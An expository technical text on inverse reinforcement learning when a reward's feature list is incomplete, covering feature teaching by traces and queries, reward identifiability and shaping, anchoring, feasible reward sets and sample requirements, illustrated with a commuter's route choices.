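In an experiment by Bobu and colleagues, an expert who knew the algorithm taught six features on a real robot arm. The researchers compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 random positions, many of them far from any trace. With ten traces, most learned features closely resembled the true ones. The hardest feature to learn penalized passing above either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them. The network learned this feature's general shape but missed the finer structure until the researchers reduced its inputs to the nine that mattered.

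Training on positions and orientations together was also difficult because the network learned spurious correlations between them. The main results therefore use one or the other. An automatic rule for choosing between them was right about 85% of the time, so a designer using this kind of teaching still has to make some choices about inputs.

The researchers then compared their method with deep maximum entropy IRL, which learned a reward from the raw positions plus the features the robot already had. In each of three tasks, one feature was missing, and the true reward gave it the same weight as one of the known features. The researchers' method received up to ten traces, and deep maximum entropy IRL received up to ten demonstrations. The demonstrations averaged 61 states and the traces 31 or 39, depending on the version of the paper. The method with traces came closer to the true reward at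 every amount of data (p < 0.0001), and the paths it planned scored better under the true reward (p = 0.0001). The error of deep maximum entropy IRL did not fall steadily as it received more demonstrations.

The setup favoured the traces, because the true reward was a weighted sum of the known features and the one the expert taught.

Another 12 people, all with technical backgrounds, taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, giving ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer to the true ones than an untrained network was. The difference between their features and the expert's was not significant (p = 0.0964), although the researchers caution that this does not mean the two were equally good.

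*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) adds a harder test in which the robot starts with no features and people teach it every feature before an expert demonstrates the task.

| What the robot lacked | Who taught it | Learned reward compared with raw-state IRL |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | Expert, real arm | Closer to the true reward |
| One feature | Novices, simulated arm | Closer to the true reward |
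| Every feature | Expert, real arm | Closer to the true reward |
| Every feature | Novices, simulated arm | No significant difference |

Even in the third row, the paths planned with the taught features were significantly better only after the researchers dropped the task with a single, simple feature, which both methods learned well. In the last row, errors in several taught features add up. The comparison puts the novices at a disadvantage, though, because the raw-state method learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

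### Proxy weights survive a badly taught feature

The ten-route example illustrates how much the quality of a taught feature matters. If the commuter teaches the learner exactly which routes have trucks and the learner refits all the weights, the weight on the river falls from 1.05 to its true value of 0, and the weight on truck-free routes rises to ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The learner's reward would then also work in the town where the trucks use the river roads.

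If the taught feature wrongly marks one of the four truck-free river routes as having trucks, the refitted weights are 0.59 on the river and 1.12 on truck-free routes. This one mistake in ten leaves more than half of the proxy weight in place, because the river still helps to predict which routes the taught feature gets wrong.

### Choosing which feature to teach first

Teaching takes effort, so it makes sense to start with the most helpful feature. Haug and colleagues propose choosing it by teaching risk, the length of the part of the true weight vector that the learner cannot observe. The teacher has a fixed list of features she could provide, such as sensors she could install. In each round, she adds the one that reduces teaching risk most, and the learner then matches her feature expectations as far as it can now observe them. The list has to be limited because otherwise she could provide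 the true reward itself as a feature and finish in one step.

Suppose the commuter's weights are −1 per minute, −1 per dollar and −3 for passing a school, and the learner observes only tolls. The teaching risk is √(10/11) ≈ 0.95. Teaching the learner about minutes would lower it to 3/√11 ≈ 0.90, and teaching it about schools would lower it to 1/√11 ≈ 0.30, so under the rule the teacher chooses schools.

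But the choice depends on the units. If the learner's list has travel time in hours, the weight on time becomes −60 and the same rule picks time, although her preferences have not changed. Teaching risk does not account for how much each feature varies between the available routes, so a teacher should put the features on comparable scales before using it.

Haug and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem because each true feature marks one block of a grid. On average over 100 random gridworlds, with 70 randomly chosen candidate features to teach and γ = 0.9, their rule did significantly better than adding features at random. It did slightly worse than a rule that simulates the learner with each remaining candidate and adds the one that leads to the best performance.

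The simulating rule is much slower, because it trains 70 learners in the first round alone. It also requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. The real learner may still do worse than the simulated one, because the two may settle on different policies with the same feature expectations. Choosing by teaching risk requires only the true weights and a description of what the learner observes.

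Requiring the true weights is still demanding, since a designer who could write them down would not need IRL. The rule suits a teacher who knows her priorities but can't fully communicate them, perhaps because the learner is a person. Someone who knows only that schools matter more to her than tolls could apply a rough version.

### Asking about features, similarities and preferences

A learner can also use a feature query, which asks a person directly whether, or how, a particular feature matters. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes a version by Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) that asks people to compare trajectories and say which features make one preferable. Suppose the commuter prefers a truck-free river route to an inland route with trucks. Her choice alone doesn't show which difference mattered, but the answer "the trucks" does. If trucks aren't on the learner's list of features, her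 answer also identifies the missing feature, although somebody still has to find data on it.

A similarity query asks which two of three trajectories are most alike, and the person doesn't have to explain why. The learner trains a network f that turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, so that the pair she chooses ends up close together. One way is to make the probability that she pairs trajectories i and j proportional to

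exp(−‖f(i) − f(j)‖²).

Suppose a person sees a truck-free river route, a river route with trucks and a truck-free inland route, and pairs the two truck-free ones. A network that distinguished only river from inland would pair the two river routes instead, so training pushes f to represent trucks. The numbers in f then serve as features. However, people may group routes by what they notice rather than what they care about. If she pairs the two river routes because the view stands out most, the learner gets a river feature but no truck feature.

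The learner can also build features from preferences. It trains one network on comparisons from many people, with shared layers that compute features and separate final weights for each person. Comparisons from one driver aren't enough to separate her features, because her total reward alone predicts all her answers. If a second driver trades trucks off against tolls differently, no single number can predict both drivers' answers, so the shared layers have to keep the two features apart. This method can recover at most m feature dimensions from m people, and it can't recover features that none of them cares about. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared their calibrated features with baselines of this kind.

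### Candidates from a language model

A language model may be able to list the features. *Robots That Know What to Ask* notes that these models make it easy to extract relevant features from a description of a task. Asked what a commuter might care about, a model would probably mention schools, trucks and tolls. That could help a designer who has forgotten a common feature. But the learner needs a way to compute each feature as well as its name, and for trucks this means a traffic survey.

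The same paper uses a language model to shorten a list of eight features. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a description of a robot carrying coffee and asked whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary. They told the model to reject a feature if its effect on behaviour was unclear. The simulated users cared about four of the features but not about the other four, which were the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. With this filter, the researchers' method matched or beat random questioning in every comparison.

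This test was easy because the simulated users had the preferences most people would have. Judging by the typical person would work less well for the commuter who likes to drive with Ana or with Ben but not with both. A filter that wrongly drops a feature also puts the true reward back outside the feature span.

### Features on the list that demonstrations neglect

*Robots That Know What to Ask* and *Asking Smarter Questions*, both by the same three researchers, address a different problem. People can't attend to everything at once, so their demonstrations may provide little information about some features. Both papers assume that the learner's list already contains every relevant feature and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Neither method can discover a feature that isn't on the list.

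*Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature its own β, which measures how carefully the person attended to it. If β is 0 for some feature, every weight on it explains the demonstrations equally well. To find such features, the robot measures how much each one varies across the demonstrations, assuming that people keep the features they attend to nearly constant. In the ten-route example, the variance across the commuter's trips is 0.09 for "truck-free" and 0.19 for "follows the river". Both would be 0.25 if she chose at random. The robot compares the observed variances with those of simulated demonstrators who attend to or ignore each feature, and picks the most probable set of neglected features.

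The learner then reports that it is uncertain how to handle a feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on that feature. When it learns the weights, it assumes a high β for that feature in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones.

In simulation, a robot received ten initial demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five targeted demonstrations. It recovered the reward faster than a robot that asked about random features, but how much faster varied with the features.

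The researchers also tested the request on a real robot arm with 12 people, who gave three demonstrations per task after one of three prompts. The robot asked with no further guidance, showed how it would currently move, or named the neglected feature. Reward, scaled by the range of true rewards in the test set, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its own motion (p < 0.001 for both differences).

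The request helped largely because it let the learner weight the demonstrations by what people were attending to. When the learner treated all demonstrations alike, reward fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When it weighted all of them as if people had focused on the right feature, the three prompts no longer differed significantly. The demonstrations themselves improved little. Some people took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer to the laptop, while others moved as far away as they could.

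### Targeted comparisons

*Asking Smarter Questions* replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons between pairs of trajectories. It uses the earlier method to sort features into well demonstrated, neglected and irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the weights on the well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks the comparison whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Most of the uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so the questions concentrate on them. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on.

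The simulations covered 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. Compared with standard active preference learning, which starts from whatever the demonstrations implied, the method recovered 13.0% more reward after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination.

When only one feature was neglected, telling people what to focus on caused reward to peak after a few questions and then decline, because answers about a single feature don't show how to trade it off against the others.

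In one study, 12 people each did two tasks, answering ten questions per task in each of four conditions. The conditions paired standard or corrected starting beliefs with an explanation or no explanation. Correcting the beliefs and giving an explanation each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and they helped more together than separately. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002). But the robot always had the correct diagnosis, so the study didn't test how well people would do if the robot misjudged which features they neglected.

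If trucks are missing from the feature list, both methods could make things worse. The commuter follows the river on 74% of her trips, so a learner might ask her to focus on the river. If she then shows it river routes, the learner would treat them as deliberate evidence about a feature she doesn't care about.

### What the help costs

The demonstrations in these experiments took little time, about 15 to 17 seconds each on the real arm. Giving ten traces per feature is more of a burden when many features are missing. A robot that starts with no features needs 30 traces to learn three, plus demonstrations to combine them. Answering comparisons is less tiring. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, participants rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8 on a workload questionnaire, against 31.7 for people who had guided the arm by hand in the earlier study. Overall workload did not differ significantly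 (17.4 for comparisons against 24.2), and the two groups were different people.

A harder problem is that people may not know which feature the learner lacks, or may know but be unable to convey it. In the studies of traces, the researchers told participants which features to teach. In the two 2026 studies, participants were told all the objectives in advance. None of these studies tested whether people can identify the missing feature on their own, and one result suggests that this is difficult. Participants who watched the robot move and had to infer what it had misunderstood often picked the wrong feature.

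Bobu and colleagues also expect trouble with abstract features such as comfort, because a person may not know where comfort is highest or how to move steadily away from it. Traces are also awkward for rules with a sharp boundary, since they are meant for features that fade gradually. The robot asks for traces only if its existing features explain a correction badly, so it would not ask if one of them were a good proxy for the missing feature.

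With enough data, adding an irrelevant feature is usually a smaller mistake than omitting one that matters. By the large-sample formula used earlier, each unneeded weight adds about 1/(2n) nats to the average log-loss after n trips, or 0.005 after 100 trips. Leaving trucks out of the ten-route example adds about 0.25 nats, and more trips don't reduce that. Irrelevant features matter more when there are only a few demonstrations. In simulations in *Asking Smarter Questions*, assuming only that the irrelevant weights were near zero improved on the standard method, but by less than the full correction did.

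## Why not simply use a richer reward class?

If an unneeded feature does so little harm, a designer might stop choosing features and let the learner assign a separate reward to every action in every state. The reward class could then represent any preference about the recorded states and actions, but it would also contain rewards that explain almost any other behaviour.

For any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, a Boltzmann-rational driver with reward r(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) follows π exactly. At the last step of a trip, the driver chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βr), which is π(a|s). These probabilities add up to 1, so the value of being in that state, including the entropy bonus, is (1/β) ln 1 = 0. The last step therefore doesn't affect the choice at the step before it, and the same argument applies at every earlier step. Schlaginhaufen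 and Kamgarpour prove this for trips of fixed length, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves it for endless discounted processes.

So with unlimited data the fit is perfect whether the commuter has firm preferences, follows her navigation app or plans badly. The model's visits to each state match hers exactly, and β can't reveal a missing feature. The fit would be imperfect only if her choices depended on earlier events, as when she resents a second toll, because π depends only on the recorded state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that searching over rewards of this form is equivalent to behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the recorded actions, so the reward contains no information beyond the policy.

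To see what goes wrong, suppose the commuter can turn left or right as she leaves home. The street on the left has a bakery, where a stop is worth 2 to her, and the street on the right has none. Both streets lead to the office, and nothing else matters to her. With β = 1 and no discounting, she turns left on 88% of trips.

| | True reward | ln π |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 0 | −0.13 |
| Turning right | 0 | −2.13 |
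| Driving along the bakery street | 2 | 0 |
| Driving along the other street | 0 | 0 |

The second reward credits the turn instead of the bakery. This does no harm in this town, because going left is worth 2 more than going right under both rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves more generally that, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same, ln π gives the same difference in value between any two policies as every other reward that fits. In the ten-route example, ln π would even account for the omitted trucks, giving each truck-free route exactly ln 9 more than the rest without any data on trucks.

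But suppose a new one-way system swaps the two streets, so that turning right leads to the bakery. The commuter now turns right on 88% of trips. A planner that maximizes the old ln π still turns left every time and earns 0 instead of 2, even though that reward had no prediction error before the change.

### One free number per state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that produces a given policy. At β = 1 they all have the form

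r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

where T gives the transition probabilities and v can be any function of the state. Whichever v the learner picks becomes the value function under the resulting reward. Setting v to 0 everywhere gives ln π. Setting it to 2 on the bakery street, 0 on the other street and 2.13 at home gives the commuter's true reward.

With n states and k actions, a reward that can differ for every state and action has nk unknown values. The policy gives only n(k−1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n values remain undetermined, one per state. For 1,000 road segments with three possible turns at the end of each, the policy gives 2,000 independent numbers for 3,000 unknowns. If the reward can also depend on the next state, as Skalse and Abate allow, there are more unknowns but no more data.

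### How one more feature can undo identification

A short list of features usually removes this ambiguity, because most shaping functions v lead to rewards outside the span. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that two weight vectors predict the same behaviour if and only if their rewards differ only by shaping, except in situations that never arise. The data therefore determine the weights when no nonzero combination of the features amounts to shaping.

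Suppose the learner's only feature records whether the commuter drives along the bakery street, and her choices determine that its weight is 2. The designer then adds a feature for turning left. Every trip in the old town has both features or neither, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 0 and 2, 2 and 0, or −5 and 7 all predict that she turns left on 88% of trips. A reward of +1 for the left turn and −1 for the bakery street is potential-based shaping, with Φ = 1 on the bakery street and 0 elsewhere.

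Some undetermined weights are harmless, such as the weight on progress towards the office, which adds the same amount to every route whatever the road layout. The weight on the left turn can cause errors if the layout changes, because the weight on the bakery street offsets it only while the turn leads to that street.

Behaviour can also determine only a limited number of weights. A single choice among ten routes reveals nine differences in reward, so with more than nine features, some combination of weights remains undetermined.

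### The same person under different conditions

If each turn and each street can have any reward, watching the commuter after the streets are swapped lets us tell whether she values the turn or the street. In the old town, her choices show that the left turn plus the bakery street is worth 2 more than the right turn plus the other street. In the new town, they show that the left turn plus the other street is worth 2 less than the right turn plus the bakery street. Together, these imply that the turns are worth the same and the bakery street is worth 2 more than the other.

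Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two agents that share a reward but face different transition probabilities or discount factors. If the two environments differ enough to be what the paper calls "value-distinguishing", either the data determine the reward up to a constant or no reward fits both agents. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition through shaping. A change in the reward is undetectable in both environments only if it is shaping in each, possibly with different potentials. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts from the same condition for experts who share a reward.

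Two environments can meet the condition and still be too similar to help much. Suppose that in the second town the left turn leads to the bakery street 90% of the time and the right turn 10% of the time. With 100 trips in each town, the standard error of the bakery weight is about 2.0, as large as the weight itself. If the second town swaps the streets completely, the standard error falls to about 0.2. Cao and colleagues likewise note that the stability of their result depends on how well conditioned a system of linear equations is.

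A reward class that always fits perfectly gives the learner no way to detect a wrong model. Data from a second environment can restore that check. With 1,000 segments and three turns, two environments supply 4,000 independent probabilities for 3,000 unknown rewards, so it is possible that no reward fits. For example, if trucks move from the inland routes to the river ones between two periods of recording, and the map stays the same, no fixed reward per route can explain both periods. The learner then knows that something is wrong, though it might be a missing feature or a wrong model of how she chooses.

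A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. On the last step, the agent's choices depend only on immediate reward, so they reveal how it differs between actions. Her earlier choices reveal how much more she values reaching one state than another. Cao and colleagues prove that these choices determine the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same at every step and two conditions hold. The agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and her possible action sequences must produce sufficiently varied state visits. The first condition fails if every move is between a junction and a street. Adding c to the reward of every junction and subtracting c/γ from that of every street would then not change her choices.

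### Restricting or anchoring the reward

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the bakery example, a single town is then enough, because the turns can't have rewards and the whole difference of 2 must come from the streets. More generally, suppose we assign a number to every state so that, within each state, all actions lead to the same expected number at the next step. One environment determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when every such assignment gives all states the same number. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that adversarial IRL needs strong conditions, such as state-only rewards and deterministic transitions, to recover a reward.

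Assuming a state-only reward makes the reward identifiable but risks misspecification. Suppose a second commuter doesn't care about the bakery but avoids the right turn, which has a reward of −2 for her because a hedge blocks her view. She also turns left on 88% of trips, so a learner with a state-only reward concludes that she likes the bakery street. After the swap, the learner predicts she will turn right, but she keeps turning left.

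Economists usually keep rewards for actions and fix some of them in advance. The constraint in the same paper is

Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

where the designer chooses the action probabilities μ and the numbers g. If μ puts all its weight on one "anchor" action, such as doing nothing, the constraint says what that action is worth in each state. The learner then needs two steps. It estimates π by classification, predicting the recorded action from the state, and then solves a linear equation for the long-run values that satisfy the constraint. The paper reports that this recovers rewards more accurately than an earlier method restricted to a fixed anchor action.

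A unique answer can still be wrong. In the bakery example, a designer might set the rewards for turning right and for driving along either street to 0, since the driver has no choice to make on the streets. The learner would then give the left turn a reward of 2 and the bakery 0. Anchors are most convincing when the designer has separate evidence for them. The paper suggests using historical outcomes under standard care to anchor rewards for medical decisions. It also warns that if people don't choose the way the model assumes, the selected reward may not be their own.

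### Keeping every compatible reward

A learner can return every reward that fits instead of picking one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect demonstrators. The designer sets a limit on how far each demonstrator may fall short of optimal, and a reward is feasible if every demonstrator stays within its limit under that reward. This definition uses no β or noise model. To fix the scale, the rewards are nonnegative and add up to 1 over all state–action pairs. Linear constraints describe the feasible set, so a linear program can search it.

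Suppose one driver always takes the expressway and the designer declares her optimal. Every reward that ranks the expressway first is feasible, whether it penalizes the school road, ignores the school or prefers the school road to the back road. A second driver takes the back road and falls short of optimal by at most 0.1. That rules out rewards under which the back road is more than 0.1 worse than the expressway. The feasible set still includes rewards that make the school road far worse than the back road and rewards that make it up to 0.1 better.

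Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator visits enough new state–action pairs and her declared shortfall is small enough. If 30% of her discounted visits are to new pairs and the earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs, the result requires a shortfall below 0.003. This is demanding, since the average reward is 0.0025 when there are 400 pairs in total, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary.

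They also show that a maximum entropy learner can do badly here, even if its β for each demonstrator is set from the declared shortfalls. In their examples, its error stays above a fixed amount, while the bound on the error of every reward in the feasible set can be made as small as desired. Maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their habitual mistakes.

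The guarantees hold only if the designer's declarations don't exclude the true reward. Declaring a shortfall of 0.1 when it is really 0.2 may exclude it. The set also always contains a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal, so the learner still needs a rule for choosing one reward from the set or a cautious way to plan with all of them.

### How many demonstrations a longer list needs

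A richer class also needs more data. Abbeel and Ng prove that their feature-matching algorithm comes within ε of the expert's return, with probability at least 1 − δ, if it has

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where k is the number of features. At γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that is about 48,000 demonstrations for 10 features and 664,000 for 100. Here ε is a twentieth of the largest possible return, which is 10.

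These numbers of demonstrations are sufficient but far larger than necessary. The factor of k arises because the proof limits the Euclidean distance between two lists of averages, so each of the k averages must be more accurate as the list grows. But Abbeel and Ng also assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so matching each average to within a fixed tolerance is enough, and the k in front of the logarithm disappears. About 4,800 demonstrations are then sufficient for 10 features and 6,600 for 100. A long list therefore needs far fewer demonstrations if the designer can assume that its weights are small in total.

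Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a reward class with more weights unavoidably needs more data. Even with a correct reward class and deterministic transitions, no method can guarantee a squared error in the weights of smaller order than d/n, where d is the number of weights and n the number of trajectories. They measure the error by how much it affects behaviour.

The benefit of adding features depends on how much of the residual they remove, because the worst-case loss from the residual is proportional to its largest value. Adding ninety irrelevant features raises Abbeel and Ng's requirement from 48,000 to 664,000 demonstrations without reducing that loss, whereas adding a single feature for trucks could eliminate it.

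As a rule of thumb from the large-sample formula used earlier, adding q weights improves prediction in the same environment if they reduce the divergence caused by misspecification by more than q/(2n) nats, where n is the number of trips. With 100 trips, the 45 pairwise products of ten features have to remove more than 0.225 nats. In the ten-route example, a separate reward for each route needs eight more weights than the river feature alone and removes 0.248 nats, so it predicts better after about 16 trips. That figure is rough because some routes that she takes on 2% of trips would not yet have appeared.

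### A small prediction error and a disastrous plan

In the bakery example, a perfectly fitted reward led to a bad plan only in a new environment. With finite data, a flexible reward can fail in the original environment too. Suppose the commuter has 1,000 equally good routes and a lane that floods, which is worth 10 less than each of them. At β = 1 she practically never takes the lane. A learner with a flexible reward, perhaps a neural network that overrates the lane because it resembles a pleasant short cut, predicts that she will take it on 1% of trips and spread the rest evenly over the other routes.

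This model's divergence from her choices is 0.01 nats. Routes sampled from it lose 0.1 per trip on average, consistent with the earlier result that a small divergence limits the loss. But the model gives the lane a probability of 1%, about ten times that of any other single route, so the lane has the highest learned reward. A planner that maximizes that reward takes the lane every day and loses 10 per trip.

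More data would expose the error slowly. If a model gives the lane a 1% probability on each trip, the probability of 100 trips without it is still 37%, and it falls below 5% only after about 300 trips. A weighted sum of minutes and tolls couldn't favour one lane without also favouring every other route with similar minutes and tolls, and the commuter's trips would reveal that error much sooner. A designer who enlarges the class to remove a residual should therefore check the resulting plans as well as the predictions, particularly on routes that the expert rarely takes.

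### A short list plus corrections

A common compromise is to keep a few features and add a correction e(s) for each state:

R(s) = w·φ(s) + e(s)

The learner maximizes the average log-probability of the demonstrations minus λ times the sum of the absolute corrections |e(s)| over all states. If λ is large, every correction is 0 and the reward is an ordinary weighted sum of the features. If λ is 0, the reward is unrestricted. For values of λ in between, the fitted model matches the expert's feature expectations exactly and her visits to each state to within λ. A state gets a correction only if the mismatch there would otherwise exceed λ.

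This works well for the commuter who likes to have exactly one colleague in the car. The weighted sum was off by 20 percentage points on each of her four routes. With λ = 0.05, the model's shares become 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, compared with her actual 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%. With 100 trips, the standard error of her share is about 5 points for each route she usually takes and about 2 points for each of the others, so with this λ the model fits the real pattern but little of the noise.

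A richer reward class works less well when a feature is missing. In the ten-route example, the learner has the river feature and a correction for each route, but no data on trucks. The table gives the share of trips on each route.

| Follows river | Truck-free | Number of routes | Commuter | River weight only | With corrections, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 4 | 18% | 14.8% | 16.75% |
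| yes | no | 1 | 2% | 14.8% | 7% |
| no | yes | 1 | 18% | 5.2% | 13% |
| no | no | 4 | 2% | 5.2% | 3.25% |

The predictions improve, but the weight on the river rises from 1.05 to 1.64, further from its true value of 0. As λ shrinks towards 0, the weight rises to ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The penalty favours explanations with few corrections, and the one with the smallest penalty is that the commuter loves the river, apart from one river route that she avoids and one inland route that she likes. Penalizing the squares of the corrections instead gives a river weight of 1.32 in the limit, which is better but still wrong. In the town where trucks use the river roads, only the river weight carries over, because the corrections apply to the old routes. With a weight of 2.20, the fitted model would take truck-free routes on 26% of trips there, compared with 36% for the plain weighted sum.

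Designers can instead use a long list of features and penalize their weights so that most stay at zero. If the list includes both trucks and the river, this method correctly gives weight only to trucks. Before fitting, the commuter takes truck-free routes 40 percentage points more often than a random driver, and river routes only 24 points more often, so the truck feature gets a weight first. After that, the remaining mismatch on the river is always smaller than the penalty, so the river's weight stays at exactly 0. The penalty also shrinks the truck weight, from 2.20 to 1.73 at λ = 0.05.

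A prior over sets of features, like the one Choi and Kim place on conjunctions, has a similar effect. With n trips, each extra weight lowers the log marginal likelihood by roughly ½ ln n, or 2.3 nats for 100 trips, so a set with only trucks beats one with trucks and the river by a factor of about 10. It beats the river alone by a factor of about e^25, because omitting trucks lowers the log-likelihood by 0.248 nats per trip. If trucks are not on the list, the same calculation strongly favours the river over an empty set.
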